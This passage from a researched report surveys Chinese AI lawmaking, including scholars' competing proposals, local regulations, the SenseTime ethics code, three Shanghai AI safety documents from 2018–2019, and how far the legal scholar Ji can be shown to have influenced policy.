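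Zhi Zhenfeng, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, prefers to start with the separate laws. In an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), he argued that AI's uses differ so much that a comprehensive law could end up as a set of empty principles. He thinks narrow rules can solve urgent problems now, while court cases and local experiments provide experience for a unified law later. His colleague Wang Yi argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that the scattered rules lack a common purpose, so they leave some gaps and regulate other things twice. Wang proposes a dedicated law with trust as its central aim.

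Sun Xiaoxia, whose work on the tensions within legal procedure bears on Ji's theory, objects to how lawmakers think about risk. In *中国人工智能立法* (2026), published in the same issue of *Twenty-First Century* as Ji's essay on accelerationism, he argues that a law built around a list of risks will reflect public anxiety more than the technology. He traces much of the danger to systems that are highly capable but have poor judgment, so he thinks the law should match a system's capability and judgment to its task. In courts and schools, judgment should come before capability. Medicine and driving require high standards of both, while media and industry can put efficiency first, within limits on matters such as copyright and truthfulness.

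Part of Sun's argument is weak. He accuses the public of a fallacy because many risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur. That is true, but a legislature has reason to act if even one is likely, and the chance of at least one occurring is higher than the chance of any particular one. His scheme also depends on measuring judgment, and he admits that nobody knows exactly where to draw the line. His criticism of the European Union's AI Act is better. The act sorts systems mainly by use, so it can miss a change in what the same kind of system can do.

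*人工智能风险的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of AI risk") also rejects the EU's risk grades, but for a reason closer to Ji's concerns. It recommends treating companies and public authorities separately, and using lawsuits after the event to deal with much of the harm that companies cause. As far as is known, Ji has not publicly proposed a way to grade risk. His fear of an alliance between platforms and the state suggests he would want to know who controls a system as well as what it does.

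The proposals would treat the same product differently. For example, five million people might use an AI agent to pay bills and move savings. Under Zhang and Yang's draft, the agent might count as critical AI because of the model behind it. The Model Law would require a licence if the service were on its list, and probably registration if not. Sun would put fairness, audits and proper procedure ahead of efficiency because the agent works in finance. Zhi would start with targeted rules. Ji would apply a law written for agents, and he has the strongest reason to ask what happens when five million of them react to the same news.

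### Where the legislation stands

China still had no comprehensive AI law in mid-October 2026, as 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) reported. In May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan for the year is less firm, requiring the responsible bodies to research and draft such legislation, with a review to follow as circumstances allow. For now, China relies on general laws on data, cybersecurity and personal information, and on ministry rules for technologies such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI.

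Local governments are moving faster. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted the first AI regulations in 2022. This year, lawmakers in Jiangsu province and in the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen have begun reviewing drafts, and Guangzhou's draft is approaching a third reading. Like the 2022 regulations, the new drafts require high-risk uses to be assessed in advance and set lighter controls for the rest.

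Two of the drafts contain something like Ji's technical due process. Jiangsu's would let people demand an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that may affect their rights in fields such as health, finance, justice and public administration. Hangzhou's directly addresses the government's use of algorithms. It provides for disclosing the basic logic and main parameters of algorithms that assist public decisions, and for keeping a record of the whole process. Either draft could help a local resident find out why her health code had turned red, but neither would guarantee her a hearing.

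Local laws cannot settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm across the country. People interviewed by 瞭望 want national law to state that AI has no legal personality and that humans are responsible. Sun would allow highly autonomous systems limited legal personality in future, but only to assign liability. A law on agents would have to choose between these positions or find another way to divide responsibility for a result that no single owner intended.

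## What have Ji and the institute contributed to guidelines, forums and policy?

Ji advises officials and companies on AI, but no public record shows that he drafted any official rule. No known AI ethics guidelines carry his name or the institute's. The closest examples come from other parts of his university and from SenseTime, an AI company whose 2022 ethics report he helped guide.

### Ethics codes close to the institute

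In 2020 SenseTime and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Qing Yuan Research Institute published a "Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development". A United Nations department included it in a guide to AI strategies the next year, as SenseTime (2021) announced. Ji's institute belongs to the same university, but the Chinese text, *AI 可持续发展白皮书* (2020), does not list Ji among its four authors. Two are from SenseTime, one is from Qing Yuan and one is from the Communication University of China. The steering committee consisted entirely of SenseTime executives.

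The code has twelve principles in four groups, on ethics, public benefit, industry and trustworthy research. Many are broad, such as respecting local culture and using AI with good intentions, but those on data are more concrete. People should be able to see, correct and delete their data, and a company should offer an alternative to anyone who declines its data agreement. Yet the same white paper advertises face-recognition gates that let several hundred thousand residents of Sichuan walk into their housing estates without stopping, and it mentions no alternative for residents who don't want their faces scanned.

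The authors leave enforcement to the companies and propose no penalties. They recommend that legal departments check compliance, that firms set up ethics and safety committees, and that the industry form an alliance whose members promise self-discipline. Shen Kui (2024), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *论软法的实施机制* that AI ethics codes have little practical effect, partly because they are voluntary and vague and give companies little reason to comply. He thinks organisational arrangements, outside pressure, incentives and links to binding law can make the codes work better.

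SenseTime did set up some of these mechanisms. By the time of its 2022 report, it was reviewing every AI product when a project began, before release and again in operation. Reviewers used 36 detailed indicators and sorted products into five classes, from no ethical risk to prohibited. The company's ethics committee, which reports to the board, had four executives and two outside experts. SenseTime did not name the experts, so it is unclear whether Ji, who sat on the report's steering committee, had any part in the reviews. The company also did not disclose how many products the reviewers had stopped.

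The government has since drafted a regulation that would require companies and universities that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the review. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the draft's title as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. China released a final trial version in April 2026.

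Ji's own part in SenseTime's work is clearer in *AI ethics*, an undated essay by the company's chief executive, Xu. It describes a joint project with Shanghai Jiao Tong University on computational law, AI governance and data ethics, which Xu hoped would turn real cases into guidelines for later problems. Xu also quotes advice from Ji, with no procedure for carrying it out. Ji says that AI's development, its risks and its ethics "must be addressed in parallel", and that successful companies will take care to protect data rights.

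SenseTime produced the 2024 white paper on ethical principles for large models with a computational law centre at the university, and the paper may have grown out of this project. It is the most likely place to find guidelines by Ji's colleagues, but the centre's name on the title page does not make Ji an author. A different group, the university's working group on AI and human intelligence, wrote the university's trial rules on AI in teaching (2025).

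### Three Shanghai documents with similar names

Three sets of proposals on AI safety appeared in Shanghai between September 2018 and August 2019, and they are easy to confuse.

Industry experts and academicians unveiled the first, the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, alongside WAIC on 18 September 2018. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reports its main demands, which included risk assessment and oversight of machines that improve or copy themselves, and a way to assign and share responsibility in each field where people use AI. The initiative also covered privacy, fair algorithms and the danger that military misuse of AI could pose to peace. The article does not name the drafters.

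The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee issued the second at its founding meeting on 2 July 2019. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) lists its eight objectives as future orientation, putting people first, privacy protection, fair algorithms, peaceful use, clear responsibility, open supervision and willingness to cooperate. At least five of these repeat themes from 2018, so this may be a revision of the earlier initiative. Shine's *Shanghai moves to beef up online security* called it a government initiative. That is roughly right, since the commission's chairman presided over the meeting and a senior city official spoke, but the committee's members came from universities, research institutes and companies.

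The city's notice does not mention Ji. The Shi Weidong it lists, vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society, is a different person whose given name is spelled the same in English.

The third document was the World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2019), dated 30 August. It carries the names of two WAIC events, the Rule of Law Forum and a summit on AI security. The news site Guangming Wang published it as an image in an article, and CSET's translators found no named authors. At the same forum, the Shanghai Law Society released a blue book on AI and law around the world. The Shanghai Information Office's *Blue book on global AI rule of law released* (2019) described it as a survey of laws, applications and cases.

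### The August guidelines

The August guidelines are the most lawyerly of the three. Their drafters planned to focus on a few problems each year and chose five for 2019: algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and legal liability. For each, they set out the risks and then a legal response.

The drafters worried about technical flaws in algorithms, designers' biases and systems whose decisions even the developers could not fully explain. They wanted tests for important applications, explainable designs and supervision by companies as well as government. On data, they favoured stricter protection of sensitive information, more sharing between public bodies and business, and research into AI that needs less data. They also wanted to widen patent protection for algorithms and grant intellectual property rights in AI-made works that were original enough.

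The employment part is bold for a conference on the AI industry. The drafters predicted that AI would replace some skilled professional work as well as routine jobs, and that the gains would go to a minority of industries and companies. They wanted the government to supervise the replacement of workers, pay for retraining and redistribute income to people AI had hurt.

Their liability rule assumes that "AI products themselves do not qualify as independent legal entities". It treats products as tools and holds designers, producers, operators and users responsible, each according to their fault. If a delivery robot knocked down a cyclist because its maker fitted a poor sensor and the delivery firm ignored a warning about it, both would pay in proportion to their fault. A hacker who steered the robot into the cyclist would be liable instead. If the accident came from a hazard that nobody could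 have predicted early in the robot's development, insurance would spread the cost.

The scheme is sensible for a robot with a bad sensor, but the drafters did not settle who has to prove the fault, and much depends on that. An injured cyclist can hardly show which line of code was wrong if the developers cannot explain the system either. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Ji's account of the courts. It would make a judge responsible as the user of a drafting program, but Ji doubts that judges can truly answer for what an algorithm produced.

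Ji's role in the guidelines is unconfirmed. He heads the sociology of law branch of the Shanghai Law Society, which was active at the forum, and the university launched his research centre at the same forum a year later. Somebody may plausibly have consulted him, but these links aren't evidence that he wrote anything. A text that Ji had shaped would probably give people some way to contest an algorithm's decision about them. These guidelines don't, although a joint text may leave out what one contributor cares about most.

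### Forums and exchanges

Ji's institute was much more visible at the 2020 Rule of Law Forum, where Shanghai Jiao Tong University unveiled his research centre. Ji said the centre would offer "a Chinese plan" for AI governance, in theory and in practice. He thanked the Shanghai Law Society and the expert advisory committee of the national AI pilot zone for their support. According to the university, the national committee on AI governance had backed the centre since it was in preparation. The speeches that day contained a research agenda and many hopes, but no draft rules.

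Ji was also the founding editor-in-chief of the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, which has devoted an issue to AI in Asia. The journal published his article on AI and judicial power online in February 2021. Publication in a journal he founded is weak evidence of outside recognition, but it made his argument available to people who do not read Chinese.

Other exchanges take place through organisations. Ji chairs the China Computer Federation's computational law association, a role that suits his theory because it puts him among the engineers who, he argues, already share in judges' decisions. His Shanghai Jiao Tong University profile also lists him as co-chair of the board of the Global AI Network of the United Nations University, the UN's academic arm, and as vice chairman of an Asian alliance on technology for sustainable development. SenseTime founded that alliance with Shanghai Jiao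 Tong University, a Singaporean AI institute and others. By late 2022 it had more than 40 member organisations from nine Asian countries and regions, including India and Saudi Arabia.

The profile gives no dates or results for these posts. Ji may well have shaped discussions in all three bodies, but no known standard or policy from any of them carries his name.

### How much of the guidelines reached Shanghai's AI law?

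On 22 September 2022 the standing committee of Shanghai's legislature adopted the *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例*, a regulation to promote the AI industry, which took effect on 1 October. Most of its 72 articles concern computing power, funding, talent and new uses for AI, and only seven make up the chapter on governance and safety. The regulation covers all five subjects of the August 2019 guidelines to some extent.

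| Subject | August 2019 guidelines | 2022 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Tests for key applications and explainable designs | Encourages testing, and asks developers of models that affect the public interest to report on them and explain them plainly (Art. 16) |
| Data | Stricter protection, with more public-private sharing | Graded opening of public data and trade in data products (Art. 18) |
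| Intellectual property | Wider patent protection for algorithms | Support for fast-track patent review (Art. 35) |
| Employment | Supervision of job replacement, retraining and redistribution | Ban on discriminatory conditions when employers use AI in hiring, scheduling or promotion (Art. 69) |
| Liability | AI as a tool, liability by fault, insurance for unforeseeable harm | Encouragement for AI insurance (Art. 36), but no rule on who pays for harm |

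The guidelines and the regulation are most alike on algorithms and insurance. Even there, the regulation is mild, since Article 16 only encourages developers to report on their models and explain them. On employment, the 2019 drafters worried about people losing their jobs to AI, while Article 69 protects people who are hired or managed with the help of an AI system. The most distinctive part of the guidelines, the rule that AI is a tool, has no counterpart in the regulation, perhaps partly because a city has little power to rewrite national liability law.

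The regulation also has features that the guidelines lack. Under Article 65, high-risk products go on a list and must pass a compliance review, while low- and medium-risk products need only disclosure in advance and controls afterwards. It also lets officials test looser rules on a small scale and list minor offences that they will not punish. Article 66 creates an expert committee on AI ethics to write guidelines, assess risks in fields such as health and public safety, and advise the government. Ji's university profile lists many lesser posts but not a seat on this committee, which would give him direct influence over the city's rules.

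Both texts could easily have drawn on the same national sources. The 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), the national committee that supported Ji's centre, published eight governance principles on 17 June 2019, two weeks before the July initiative and ten weeks before the August guidelines. The principles called for transparent, explainable and auditable systems, respect for privacy, and clear responsibilities for developers and users. The last principle is "agile governance" (敏捷治理), a phrase that also appears in Article 4 of the Shanghai regulation but not in the August guidelines. This suggests that the regulation took the phrase from the national principles rather than from the Rule of Law Forum.

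Other models included the fuller ethical norms that the national committee issued in September 2021. CSET noted in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the norms did not specify how they would be enforced. Shenzhen's legislators passed an AI regulation on 30 August 2022 with a chapter on governance principles and measures. People drafting AI rules in China at the time shared many ideas, and most of them would have written something about explanation, privacy and discrimination even if they had never heard of Ji.

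### Evidence of influence

The best evidence of Ji's influence is his role as a consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national AI pilot zone, which has given him a formal channel for advising officials. But the role alone does not show what he recommended or whether anyone acted on it.

Citations can show that other scholars use Ji's work, though scholars also cite articles to reject them. Citations don't measure his contribution to policy, because officials who borrow an idea rarely cite anyone.

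Texts that Ji helped to draft would be more convincing evidence of his influence on policy. The clearest published link is his place on the steering committee of SenseTime's 2022 report, which is a company document. By contrast, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) carries the name of the research project behind it, so if one of its more unusual clauses appeared in a national AI law, observers would know whose draft to compare it with. Showing that Ji influenced legislation through the 2019 Shanghai guidelines would require evidence that he worked on them and that the legislators used them, and so far there is no support for either.

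Similarities between Ji's ideas and later law are the hardest evidence of influence to interpret. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued a rule that AI may not decide cases, as Ji had already argued in print. But the courts had already described AI drafts as only references for judges, so the judges who wrote the rule hardly needed Ji for the principle. Article 16 of the Shanghai regulation calls for understandable explanations, which resembles Ji's technical due process, but he published his article on that idea only in 2024, after the regulation and long after Citron had developed the idea.

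Article 63 is the part of the regulation closest to Ji's field. It supports "smart judicial" systems and promotes AI for sorting cases, collecting evidence and analysing legal documents. It does not require that the judge make the decision, and it gives defendants no way to challenge the software's findings.
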